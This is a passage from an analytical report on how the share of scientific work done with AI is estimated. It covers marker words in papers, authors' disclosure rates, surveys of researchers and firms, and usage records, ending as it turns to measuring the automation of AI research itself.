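Saad and Ting's method corrects for length, but they still have to guess how astronomers would have written after 2020 without AI. They get 54% by assuming that human use of marker words would have kept rising as it had before. If it had instead stopped rising in 2020, the estimate would be 80%.

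#### People who write like chatbots

The second assumption fails if people adopt the models' vocabulary in their own writing. Holzwarth and colleagues cite some evidence of this in speech, but expect the effect on papers to be smaller and slower than that of direct AI editing. That is plausible for 2023, when use of these words jumped within months, but it becomes less certain each year as researchers read more AI-edited papers.

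Lee looked for signs of copying within individual abstracts. If new words were spreading one at a time, they should not systematically replace old ones. In 2026, 7.3% of abstracts with a newly popular word also contained an older verb meaning "take a look at", compared with 12.7% of other abstracts. There was no such difference in 2019. The 2026 difference fits a model rewriting the whole text, though an author who had fully adopted the new style would produce the same pattern.

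One word in the Korean data, "structural", fits the AI explanation less well. It appeared in about 2% of abstracts in 2019 and 15% in 2026, but the five models Lee tested used it in no more than 6% of theirs. Other prompts or models might explain the difference, as might people imitating each other.

The 1,000 papers from 2021 show that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing from that time for AI, but they can't settle how often it makes that mistake now. People have since spent three years reading chatbots' prose and may have started to write like it.

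#### Authors who delete the telltale words, and models that stop using them

These two changes lower the estimates. In astronomy, "delve" peaked in 2024, after it had become famous as a sign of ChatGPT, and then fell towards its old level, while "underscore" kept rising. Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing such words. If so, part of the gap between British and Korean papers reflects differences in how well authors remove signs of AI use.

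The words that models favor also change. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024, used a verb meaning "contribute" in 77% of the Korean abstracts it drafted for Lee, while two of the company's 2026 models used it in 5% and 6%. The share of real abstracts containing the verb rose to 11.9% in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026. An analyst who relied on that word would have concluded that researchers were using AI less, while other markers were reaching new highs.

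Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted astronomy papers used marker words at 3.5 times the human rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. An analyst who still assumed a factor of 3.5 in 2026 would underestimate how many papers had AI help. For example, if 80% of papers had AI help and used marker words at 1.5 times the human rate, the average across all papers would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.4 times the human rate. The analyst would then estimate the share of papers with AI help as (1.4 − 1) / (3.5 − 1), or 16%.

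Saad and Ting avoid this by remeasuring the factor from papers that declare AI use. The correction works only if authors who declare AI use write like those who use it without declaring it. If marker words were twice as common in the declared papers as in the undeclared ones, the 2025 estimate would rise by 22 percentage points.

### What a high figure establishes

Some of these errors raise the estimates and others lower them, but they are too small to explain the rise since 2023. Different teams found the rise using different words, in different fields and in two languages. By late 2025, AI had probably helped write most biomedical papers and about half or more of astronomy papers. This is strong evidence of adoption, including by authors who do not declare it, since only 0.81% of the 2025 astronomy papers contain a declaration. None of the figures measures how much of the writing AI did.

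These estimates are even less informative about the rest of the research. In the imagined cancer laboratory, writing takes 10 of the 100 days. If AI helped with 89% of the laboratory's papers, it could be doing 8.9% of all the work by writing those papers from start to finish, or about 0.9% by only doing editing that would take a person one day.

Traces of AI writing in a Methods section suggest that a chatbot helped to describe the experiment, but a person may have designed it and spent 50 days in the lab carrying it out. Faster writing can still affect how much researchers publish. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) link the use of language models to a higher output of manuscripts, though more manuscripts don't necessarily mean more experiments.

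The methods also miss AI help that doesn't affect the prose. If a model proposed the compound, planned the experiments and wrote the analysis code, but the postdoc wrote the paper alone, all three methods should classify the paper as human-written. A colleague who did all the research without AI but asked a chatbot to rewrite the discussion could easily end up in the 89%.

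## How often do authors declare their use of AI, and what distorts the declarations?

Marker words suggest that AI helped to write a large share of recent papers, but most of those papers never mention it. The share of papers that declare AI use ranges from 0.1% across all fields since 2023 to about half of new mathematics papers in November 2026. Much of this difference must come from the dates of the counts and from what authors choose to say, since mathematicians surely do not use AI hundreds of times as much as other scientists.

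### What journals ask for

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, said that AI cannot be an author and that researchers must declare their use of it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) collected the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025 about 70% had an identifiable policy on AI, with 3,556 requiring disclosure, 27 banning AI and 2 allowing it without disclosure. The other 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October nearly 800 more required disclosure.

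Most journals ask for the declaration in the methods section, in the acknowledgements or just before the references. A few ask for it only in the submission system or the cover letter, which readers don't see.

It is less clear what authors have to declare. Many journals exempt language editing, but Bradford quotes the data scientist Alex Glynn, who objects that "light editing" has no clear boundary. A doctoral student in the cancer laboratory might ask a chatbot to correct the grammar of the discussion section and accept four rewritten sentences, which the student could reasonably call either editing or writing. The policies that He and Bu counted also concern only text, so the laboratory could comply fully without mentioning that a chatbot had planned its experiments.

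### 76 declarations in 75,172 papers

He and Bu, both at Peking University, then checked whether authors comply. They searched 164,579 full papers in two steps:

1. A program looked for the names of AI tools, general terms such as "artificial intelligence", and words such as "use" and "assist". This produced 2,560 short passages.
2. A language model read each passage and decided whether the authors were declaring help with writing. This step removed the many papers that described AI as part of an experiment.

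Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) contained a declaration of AI use. The share rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. The size of this 43-fold increase is very uncertain because the starting share represents only about one paper, compared with about 36 in the final quarter, assuming the papers were spread evenly over the nine quarters.

The count also leaves out authors who declared only that AI had written their code, those who told the editor but not the reader, and any whose wording the first step missed. Library Learning Space describes a simpler search, which found 1,759 papers up to August 2024 that mention ChatGPT in their acknowledgements. That search provides many examples to study, but it misses declarations that name other tools or appear in other sections. Without the number of papers searched, the total also doesn't show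 how common such declarations are.

Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy. He and Bu suggest that these policies may be encouraging some authors to be open about using AI. But if journals with policies publish about 70% of all papers, we would expect roughly the same share even without any effect from the policies. The sample is too small to settle this, and some journals may have adopted their policies too recently to affect papers already submitted.

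### Where "one in 40" comes from

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) opens with a different figure from the same research: only one in 40 papers suspected of using AI admits it. He and Bu obtained this by dividing their estimate of AI content in early 2025 by the share of papers with a declaration. They give the ratio as about 40, which implies AI content of about 17%:

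17.2% / 0.43% = 40

One in 40 is 2.5%, which is 25 times the headline figure of 0.1%. Part of the difference arises because 0.1% is a share of all papers, including those written without AI. The rest arises because the 0.1% is an average going back to the first months after ChatGPT's release, while the 2.5% covers a single quarter two years later.

The wording "one in 40 papers" is stronger than the evidence supports, however, because He and Bu used the mixture method of Liang and colleagues, which cannot identify individual papers that used AI. AI content of 17% could mean that AI wrote 17% of the abstracts entirely, or that it wrote about a third of the text in half of them. In the second case, only one AI user in 116 declared it.

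A reader of Times Higher Education objected that the suspected authors may not have used AI. The researchers He and Bu acknowledge that formulaic or non-native English can cause false positives. But if 0.43% were the true rate of AI use, nearly all of the 17% would have to be false positives, and in tests the method was off by only a few percentage points.

More importantly, many authors who didn't declare their use of AI broke no rule, either because their journal had none or because it exempted what they did. Glynn told Bradford he would call failure to disclose "a lie". That may be fair to an author who knows the rule and ignores it, but the ratio of 40 to 1 cannot show how many authors did so.

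### What researchers say they do

Researchers say they are much more open than this about using AI. In 2025 the publisher Springer Nature and a consultancy surveyed 1,017 researchers, and 69% said they used AI frequently or occasionally (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026, *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*). A third said they had never disclosed their use when submitting or publishing, while 39% said they always did. In medicine, 70% said they always disclosed it and only 9% said they never did.

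These answers are hard to reconcile with the published papers. If AI had helped with 17% of papers and 39% of those had a declaration, declarations would appear in 6.7% of all papers, about 15 times the share that He and Bu found. Some respondents may have declared their AI use to editors through the submission system. Others may have meant that they disclose whatever they consider worth disclosing, or given the answer that sounded right. The figure of a third who never disclosed could also be misleading if it includes people who had no AI use to report.

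### Why authors stay silent

Some authors may not declare their use of AI because they fear stigma. Times Higher Education put this explanation in its headline, but He and Bu offer it only as a possibility, and they did not ask any authors. They cite experiments on how people judge AI users. *The transparency dilemma* by Schilke and Reimann (2025) reports that disclosing AI use erodes trust, and *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) reports that people who use AI are judged less favourably. Authors may therefore be right to expect a penalty, if reviewers react as the participants did, but the experiments don't show whether that expectation stops them from disclosing. In the Springer Nature survey, 47% of senior academics said they always disclosed, compared with an average of 39%. This could be because established researchers have less to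 fear, but they are also more cautious users and may have less to declare.

*Unclear rules.* The evidence here is more direct. When He and Bu used two language models to sort the journals' policies, the results differed mainly for policies that used the words "open" or "liberal" but also required disclosure. An author in a hurry could easily miss that requirement. Another reader of Times Higher Education, who has long used voice recognition software because of a disability, could not see how a rule on "AI" would exclude it. Publishers have only recently begun to agree on categories of AI use. Their trade association, STM, issued recommendations for classifying and labelling it in September 2025.

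Almost nobody has measured how often authors forget to declare their use of AI, but one small experiment is suggestive. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), the mathematician Hendrik De Bie describes writing to authors about 152 new preprints and politely asking them to state whether they had used AI. He received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement when they revised their paper. People who agree so readily were probably not hiding anything. They may have forgotten, or not realized that anyone wanted to know. Authors with something to hide would be more likely to ignore the email, so the replies cannot show how common concealment is.

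Authors may leave out uses of AI that they consider too minor to mention. Respondents to the Springer Nature survey used AI mostly for translation and summarising, followed by writing and editing. Yet only 8 of De Bie's 152 preprints declared help with language, typesetting or figures alone, while 53 declared help with the mathematics. Mathematicians may use AI differently from other researchers, and some of the 53 probably used it for language as well, but the numbers are consistent with authors omitting minor uses. A complete statement can include uses that few people would think to report. For example, *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026), an essay that calls on journals to require detailed statements, declares that a model helped its author recall words from their definitions.

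### Mathematics, where authors want the credit to be right

Mathematicians went from rarely declaring AI use to declaring it often within a few months. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share was only 4% in April 2026. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. De Bie checked every new preprint in two areas of mathematics during one week in September and found that 40% declared some AI use. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers did, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* in Quanta Magazine.

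| Source | Papers | What the authors declared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | All fields, first quarter of 2025 | AI help with writing | 0.43% |
| Saad and Ting | Astronomy, 2025 | AI help | 0.81% |
| Abrishami | Mathematics preprints, April 2026 | AI use | 4% |
| Abrishami | Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | AI use | 25% |
| De Bie | Preprints in classical analysis and representation theory, 14–18 September 2026 | AI use of any kind | 40% |
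| De Bie | The same preprints | AI use for the mathematics | 35% |
| Quanta Magazine | New mathematics papers, late November 2026 | AI contributions | About half |

The mathematics rows do not form a single series, because De Bie read papers by hand in two areas while Abrishami covered the whole subject. "About half" is also open to interpretation. In De Bie's sample, 35% of preprints declared mathematical use, 40% declared any use, and 44% had some kind of statement, including the 4% that declared no use. Half would be a modest increase on any of these figures. If "contributions" meant only substantial ones, the right comparison would be Abrishami's 6%, and the increase would be roughly eightfold. The first reading seems much more likely.

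One reason mathematicians declare their use of AI so much more is what they get credit for. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) describes an "ownership culture" built around priority and publication records. A mathematician who doesn't disclose a chatbot's proof takes unearned credit for a discovery, unlike a biologist who doesn't disclose a chatbot's grammar corrections. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in 2026, lists among the field's values that results belong to specific authors, who take the credit and answer for errors. It also calls for mathematicians to disclose their use of AI tools, as The Indian Express reports in *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

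The declaration holds that only people can be authors. Some mathematicians refused to sign it because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof may deserve authorship, according to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that once a company has released a model to the public, the model is a tool, so researchers should disclose what it did but need not add its makers as authors. All of these positions favour telling readers what the AI did.

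The preprint site arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, The Insider reports. It also bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence that they did not check a model's output, according to The Aperiodical. The ban could discourage disclosure if authors fear that declaring AI use will make moderators look harder for mistakes.

AI companies have a different motive, since declaring a model's contribution advertises the model. Revue21's *Maths et IA* recounts that OpenAI released over 700 mathematical papers without named authors in October 2026. Anthropic credited a November paper on a 1979 conjecture to its model Claude, according to The Random Archivist's *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*. Anthropic also pays mathematicians to write up results its models found. The mathematician Terence Tao objects that this lets the company choose who writes the paper, according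 to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026).

A company has little reason to understate its model's role in a result, but it may be tempted to understate that of the people involved. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that several thousand people signed an open letter against a student competition at Caltech that Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to support, partly because they feared AI companies would take credit for the students' work. Both companies later withdrew. When outsiders cannot use the model that produced a result, they also have difficulty checking how much human guidance it needed.

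Company papers could therefore have added to the November figure, if the count included them. They cannot explain most of the earlier rise, because the August and September counts came before OpenAI's October release, and the people De Bie wrote to seem to have been mostly ordinary researchers posting preprints.

### More use or more candour?

As with patents, the share of papers with a declaration is the share that used AI multiplied by the disclosure rate, if nobody declares AI use falsely. Between April and August, the declared share in mathematics rose by a factor of 6.25. Growth in AI use alone could explain this only if no more than 16% of the April preprints had used AI, since 6.25 × 16% is 100%. If 40% of the April preprints had used AI in some way, use could have grown by a factor of at most 2.5 by August, so the disclosure rate must have risen by a factor of at least 2.5.

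Nobody has a good estimate of AI use in mathematics for April. Some of the growth was certainly real, because models became able to do mathematical research in 2026. Etingof and Gerovitch write that models can now produce a decent result within an hour. But if language editing and literature searches count as use, a share above 16% seems plausible for April, so authors probably also became more candid about using AI.

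Statements that no AI was used could help to distinguish greater candor from greater use of AI. If authors become more candid, both kinds of statement should become more common, but if they only use AI more, declarations of use should rise while "no AI" statements become rarer. De Bie found just 6 "no AI" statements in 152 preprints. If those statements are true, actual use in his sample could have been anywhere from 40% to 96%, because AI may or may not have been used for the 85 preprints without a statement.

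A new Springer rule could also help separate growing use of AI from growing candour about it. Springer has told a journal board on which De Bie serves that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026. Researchers' working habits will hardly change in the week the form changes, so a sudden jump in declarations then would mostly reflect candour. A steady rise over the following year, under the same form, would be better evidence of growing use. This comparison was impossible for He and Bu, who did not know when each journal had introduced its policy. Analysts would also need to count only the first versions of papers. Otherwise, the authors who promised De Bie a statement would be counted as new AI users when they revise, although they had done the work months before.

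Some authors would still falsely tick "no AI" if the forms were compulsory. Analysts can identify some of them from marker words, but only when AI helped with the writing. To measure help with a proof, they would need the same kind of confidential survey as for patents. Repeating the survey each year would show whether use or the disclosure rate had changed.

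## What do surveys of researchers and firms show about AI use?

Researchers who don't disclose AI use in their papers may still report it in an anonymous survey. Publishers, AI companies, central banks and statistical offices have all run such surveys. Their estimates of the share using AI range from 20% to 84% for researchers and from 18% to 78% for US businesses, almost as wide a spread as in the estimates from marker words. Differences in how the question is worded and in who is surveyed each explain much of the disagreement.

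### Six surveys of researchers

Three publishers have run large international surveys. Springer Nature collected 10,480 responses from 117 countries in March 2026 (*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, 2026). Wiley surveyed 2,430 researchers in August 2025 for *ExplanAItions 2025* (2025), and Elsevier surveyed 3,234 in August and September 2025 for *Researcher of the Future*. The journal *Nature* also polled 1,907 scientists, according to BizPac Review's *Scientists feel super negative about AI, new poll finds* (2026).

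The other two surveys cover narrower groups. *Who uses AI in research, and for what?* (Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues, 2026) covers two German research organisations, the Max Planck Society and the Fraunhofer Society. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) covers 1,260 social scientists who work with quantitative data.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted as use | Result |
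|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | March 2026 | 10,480 researchers in 117 countries | Frequent use for gathering information and editing | Nearly 50% |
| *Nature*, via BizPac Review | Reported June 2026 | 1,907 scientists who responded to a poll | Use for research, by frequency | 25% daily, 26% weekly, 15% monthly, 34% never |
| Wiley, *ExplanAItions 2025* | August 2025 | 2,430 researchers worldwide | Use for any aspect of work | 84% |
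| Wiley, *ExplanAItions 2025* | August 2025 | The same people | Use for research or publication tasks | 62% |
| Elsevier, *Researcher of the Future* | August–September 2025 | 3,234 researchers in 113 countries | Having used AI for work | 58% |
| Chugunova and colleagues | June 2024 | 6,215 researchers, after an invitation to all staff | Use of AI tools for work, by frequency | 25.9% daily, 22.2% never |
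| Anthropic | February–March 2026 | 1,260 social scientists, recruited with an offer of Claude accounts | Having used generative AI to aid research | 81% |
| Anthropic | February–March 2026 | The same people | Use of a coding agent more than once a week | 20% |

### How the question changes the answer

Wiley's two figures come from the same people in the same month, so the 22 percentage points between them must be researchers who use AI at work but not for research or publication, perhaps for emails, teaching or administration. The 62% is therefore the better measure of how far AI has spread through research. It also rose less over the year, by 17 points from 45%, while use for any aspect of work rose by 27 points, from 57% to 84%.

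Anthropic's two figures, 81% and 20%, are further apart because the second question asked about a more advanced tool and more frequent use. The first question was "Have you previously used genAI models to aid your research process?", so a sociologist who used a chatbot for research once in 2023 would count. The second counted only people who used coding agents more than once a week. These agents can write an analysis program, run it and correct it without a person directing each step.

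A survey of 322 members of a US association for public policy research, reported in PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026), helps separate the effect of how often people use AI from the effect of which tool they are asked about. In the past year, 84% had used a general-purpose AI assistant for research or policy analysis, and nearly two-thirds used one every week. Only 29% had used AI coding tools. The figure is about 20 points lower for weekly use and 55 points lower for coding tools, so most of Anthropic's gap probably comes from the tool as well.

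The difference matters because a coding agent can automate an analysis, while a chatbot more often helps a person who is still doing it. For social science in early 2026, the 20% figure better indicates how many people could hand over whole tasks. It is slightly too low even for that date, because Anthropic asked only about command-line agents and missed people who used agents only through desktop apps.

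Percentages for single tasks can also mislead because they may not be shares of all respondents. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026) reports from Elsevier's survey that 61% use AI to find and summarise new studies, but only 58% have used AI for work at all, so the 61% is probably not a share of all respondents. If it is a share of those who use AI for work, about 35% of the researchers surveyed use AI to find and summarise studies. The same calculation reduces the share who use it to analyse data from 38% to about 22%.

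### Who answers

Wiley and Elsevier asked researchers nearly the same question at the same time, and found that 84% and 58% of respondents, respectively, used AI. People who answer a survey about AI may differ from those who ignore it, which could explain some of the gap. The gap is too large to be random error, which is only a couple of points with thousands of respondents.

The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, meaning the number of users divided by the number of non-users:

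odds among respondents = true odds × (response rate of users / response rate of non-users)

Suppose 60% of researchers use AI, so the ratio of users to non-users is 1.5. If users are twice as likely as non-users to answer a survey, the ratio among respondents is 3, and 75% of respondents are users. If non-users are twice as likely to answer, 43% of respondents are users. Collecting more responses in the same way doesn't correct this bias.

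Elsevier's 58% corresponds to odds of 1.38 and Wiley's 84% to odds of 5.25. If Elsevier's respondents were typical and the gap came only from who responded, AI users were 3.8 times as likely as non-users to answer Wiley's survey. That seems high, so people may also have understood the questions differently. Some of Elsevier's respondents may have taken "work" to mean research, which would fit with 58% being close to Wiley's 62% for research and publication.

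Recruitment can produce unrepresentative samples. *Generative artificial intelligence usage by researchers at work* (2024) analyses answers from about 1,650 researchers, 48% of whom said their work directly involved studying or developing AI, a far higher share than among researchers in general. Even so, a third of the sample had never used tools like ChatGPT at work, and only 6.2% used them every day. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists who program* (2025) recruited participants through mailing lists in the research team's own professional networks, which favours people who resemble the team.

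Publishers' surveys mostly reach people who publish papers. Chemistry World reports that nearly all respondents to Wiley's 2024 survey had submitted an article or planned to soon. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) drew its respondents from a more systematic list, the verified authors in the literature database Semantic Scholar, but this list also leaves out technicians and industrial researchers who rarely write papers.

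Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered free access to its most expensive kind of individual account, and it expects the respondents to be heavier users of AI than the people who didn't reply. The respondents were fairly similar to an earlier group who had received a more general invitation. This suggests that the free accounts did not distort the sample much, but the comparison doesn't cover researchers who would ignore both emails.

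Response bias can also make a survey understate AI use. Of the scientists who answered *Nature*'s poll, almost 48% felt negative about AI and 30% felt positive. People who dislike AI may have been more likely to respond, which would raise the share of respondents who never use it.

### Starting from a staff list

Chugunova and colleagues avoided some of these problems by inviting every employee of the two German organisations. With a staff list, researchers can check whether respondents match the whole staff in age, job and other characteristics. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research* (2025) describes the 6,215 researchers who completed the survey as broadly representative of the two organisations.

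The invitation also went to people unlikely to join a mailing list about AI. In an interview in Horizons, *It's difficult for AI to achieve a high degree of precision*, Chugunova divides the researchers into line managers, analysts and "doers". The doers were the most sceptical about AI, which offers little to someone whose work is manual. An online panel that attracted mainly analysts would overstate how widely a laboratory uses AI.

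Non-response can still bias a survey that uses a staff list, because employees can ignore the invitation and those who respond may use AI more than their colleagues, even if they match the staff in age and gender. Two well-funded German organisations also don't represent science in general.

Still, the German figures are a useful check on *Nature*'s poll. In June 2024, 22.2% of the German researchers never used AI for work. Two years later, 34% of *Nature*'s respondents never used it for research, and the share of daily users was almost the same in both surveys. At face value, this means that AI use stagnated or fell, while Wiley, Elsevier and every count of marker words showed rapid growth. Part of the difference must come from *Nature*'s narrower question. Self-selection could explain the rest. Even if use had not changed, non-users would have needed to be only 1.8 times as likely as users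 to answer the poll to produce the higher figure.

### What the sponsors gain

Most of these organisations have a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic sells a coding agent. Springer Nature is developing AI products for researchers, and its announcement of the survey calls for "tailored AI tools for research". Wiley's report recommends integrating scholarly content, which Wiley sells, into the chatbots researchers already use. Library Learning Space reports that Research Solutions, a vendor, surveyed more than 400 professionals and found that 58% used AI at least daily, over twice the share in *Nature*'s poll.

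A sponsor can influence how a survey comes across by choosing the questions and the headline, without inventing any answers. Wiley called its press release *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers*, although the figure for research and publication was 62%. But sponsors also publish results that don't obviously help them. Anthropic reported that four out of five social scientists had not adopted the kind of tool it sells, and *Nature*, which belongs to Springer Nature, reported that more respondents thought AI was harming science (31%) than helping it (23%).

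### Younger researchers and desk work

Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable than its overall percentage, as long as the bias is similar for each group. On career stage, surveys with very different recruitment agree:

- Around 48% of Springer Nature's respondents with less than three years' experience frequently used AI to gather information and improve papers, against 34% of those with 20 years or more.
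- Among software engineering researchers, *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (2026) found that 86% of early-career, 79% of mid-career and 66% of advanced-career respondents used generative AI for research.
- Just over a quarter of the doctoral students and postdocs in Anthropic's survey regularly used coding agents. The rate among tenured professors was less than half of that.
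- Younger researchers at the German organisations were more familiar with AI tools.

Only an odd pattern of non-response would produce the same result in all four, so the difference is probably real. A survey with too many professors will therefore understate use.

The surveys agree less on which tasks researchers use AI for most. Elsevier's respondents used it most for finding and summarising studies, followed by literature reviews. Noticeably fewer used it to draft grant proposals, analyse data or write papers. Social scientists in Anthropic's survey used it most for writing code, which 97% of coding agent users and 77% of other AI users had done. Only a third of all AI users had drafted prose with it. In the German survey, the most common uses included testing ideas, writing code and drafting papers. Fields differ in how much code they need, and each survey offered its own list of tasks,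 so small differences in rank mean little, but the top tasks in all three surveys are desk work.

### Firms: 18% or 78%?

Companies do a great deal of R&D, which surveys of academics hardly cover. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from late 2025. The Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used AI. A survey of individuals found that 41% of the workforce used generative AI at work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed executives and estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

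Allen thinks the gap probably exists mainly because the surveys weight firms differently. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, and 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees. The Atlanta Fed weights each firm by its employment. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI most.

The Census Bureau's figures suggest that weighting explains only part of the gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weight the Census answers by employment, which raises the figure from 18% to 32%, still 46 points below the Atlanta Fed's. The rest must come from other differences, several of which Allen also discusses. Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever fills in the Census form, or may feel pressure to report it. Census respondents may think only substantial use counts.

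Non-response adds uncertainty. About 117,000 businesses answered the Census Bureau's questions, around 10% of those it asked. If 18% of the firms that answered used AI and only 10% of those that didn't answer did, the true share would be 10.8%.

Question wording also affects survey results for firms. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed this to "in any of its business functions". Allen's figures imply that the reported share of manufacturers using AI rose from about 5% to 12% with the change. A chemist in a research department doesn't obviously produce goods or services, so the older question may have missed AI use in R&D.

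### Which firm surveys ask about R&D?

Most headline figures count AI use anywhere in a company. The OECD reports that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% in 2023. Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports 55%, up 17 percentage points in a year. In NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), central banks and a university asked nearly 6,000 executives in four countries the same questions, and 69% of firms reported some use. All three figures include firms that use a chatbot to answer customers but do no research.

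The German research institute ZEW asks firms which kinds of AI application they use, not what they use them for. Its questionnaire, reproduced in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), lists text and image analysis, generative AI, machine learning, automated workflows and physical systems such as robots. A drug company could tick "machine learning" because it uses it to forecast sales or to search through molecules, so that answer alone would not show whether the company uses AI in R&D.

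Two statistical agencies ask firms about using AI for research. Eurostat lists "research and development (R&D) or innovation activity" as one of seven purposes for which a firm might use AI, according to the copy of its variable list in AllThatStats' *Statistical classification of economic activities in the European Community*. In the United States, the Census Bureau's latest supplement covers 15 business functions, including R&D, according to *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026).

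The answers suggest that only a minority of the firms that use AI use it for research. A table from Spain's statistical office, INE, shows that 12.38% of firms use AI and 24.11% use it for R&D or innovation. The second figure must be a share of the firms that use AI, so about 3% of all Spanish firms in the survey use it for this purpose. Mreža's *Skoro 20 % tvrtki u EU koristi AI* reports that the most common purposes across the European Union are marketing and sales and the organisation of business processes. In the US supplement, firms that use AI most often use it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). R&D is not among the top three, so at most 41% of AI-using firms, or about 7% of all firms, use AI for it.

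Because most firms do no research, 3% and 7% are not necessarily low. If, hypothetically, 10% of Spanish firms did R&D or innovation, 3% would mean that nearly a third of them used AI for it. The right denominator is the number of firms that do research or, better still, the number of research staff they employ. "Innovation" is also broader than R&D, and could include a hotel asking a chatbot for new menu ideas.

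An industry's overall rate of AI use is a poor measure of AI use in R&D. The OECD reports that 36.8% of firms in professional and scientific services use AI, but Allen points out that in the United States this kind of category also includes lawyers, accountants and advertising agencies. It leaves out pharmaceutical companies, which do a lot of research but count as manufacturers.

Bonney and colleagues also report that 66% of US firms that use AI say it only augments tasks rather than replacing them. Among the firms that have replaced tasks, 71% have replaced only a small number. These answers come close to separating augmentation from automation, but they cover all of a firm's work, so a company that automated most of its laboratory analysis would count the same as one that automated a few invoices.

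### Records of what people ask AI to do

AI companies have usage records, which don't depend on people's memory or willingness to answer. The Anthropic Economic Index draws on anonymised records of how people use Claude, and OpenAI has studied ChatGPT use. Researchers can check survey answers about which tasks people bring to AI against such records, although the records have limitations too.

One difficulty is deciding which conversations are research. An analyst can compare each request with lists of the tasks that different occupations do, as Baily and colleagues did for scientists. But this classifies the request, not the person making it. A student's chemistry homework can look like a chemist's work, which overstates research use. Research use is understated when a political scientist's request for a script to clean election data is mistaken for a programmer's work. This second error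 could be large, given how many of Anthropic's social scientists use AI to write code.

An analyst can try to distinguish automation from augmentation by checking whether the user leaves with a finished result or questions and rewrites it along the way. But the record doesn't show what happens after the conversation, when the user may redo the whole task by hand or throw the result away. A long exchange can also consist of a person correcting a model that does nearly all of the work. And if each conversation counts equally, a request that replaces ten days of analysis has the same weight as one that fixes a comma.

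People who never use AI leave no records, so these data alone can't give an adoption rate. Each company's records also cover only its own service. In Anthropic's survey, 86% of coding agent users had Claude Code and 31% had OpenAI's Codex, so at least some used both, and neither company's records would cover all of their work. Laboratories that run a model on their own computers, perhaps to protect unpublished results, may not appear in any company's records.

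### Time spent with AI and work handed over

Surveys come closest to measuring the amount of AI use when they ask about hours. In the central-bank surveys, executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and US employees for about 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. Time spent using AI doesn't measure the task share, because a person might spend an hour with a chatbot to save ten minutes, or ten minutes instructing an agent that then does a day's work. Many surveys also ask whether AI saves time, and 85% of Wiley's respondents said it had made them more efficient. People's estimates of such gains need to be checked against timed work.

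Surveys of researchers rarely ask what fraction of the work AI has taken over. The UK is preparing a national survey of AI in research, and RAND Europe's *AI in research* lists three broad questions for it: how researchers use AI, what helps or hinders them, and how policy can support responsible use. To help measure the fraction, the part on how researchers use AI could ask respondents to go through their last project stage by stage and estimate how many days of their own work AI had replaced.

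If everyone in the cancer laboratory used AI every day, the laboratory would give the same answer to every question about frequency in the six surveys whether AI did 2% of its work or 22%. AI would do 2% if a chatbot summarised papers and replaced 2 of the 15 days of reading. It would do 22% if agents also carried out the 10 days of data analysis and the 10 days of writing the paper.

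## How is the automation of AI research itself measured?

Companies that develop AI could answer many of the questions that surveys leave open. Their research happens almost entirely on computers, so they can record who or what wrote each change to a program, how long an AI agent worked on it and how much computing power the agent used. Their staff also often use new models before the public can, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop that the research centre CSET held in July 2025.

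Most of these records stay inside the companies, which also sell the tools whose effects they are measuring. Toner and colleagues call the published information "patchy" because companies have little reason to pay for careful measurement, want to hide their methods from competitors and may select figures that appeal to investors.

Outside reviewers sometimes see more than the public does. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic supplied unpublished results from its monitoring for signs of faster AI research, the questions in its staff survey, and five passages it had removed from the public version.

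### What a company could measure

In a 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. Seven relate directly to how much of the research AI does, and others concern safety and human oversight.

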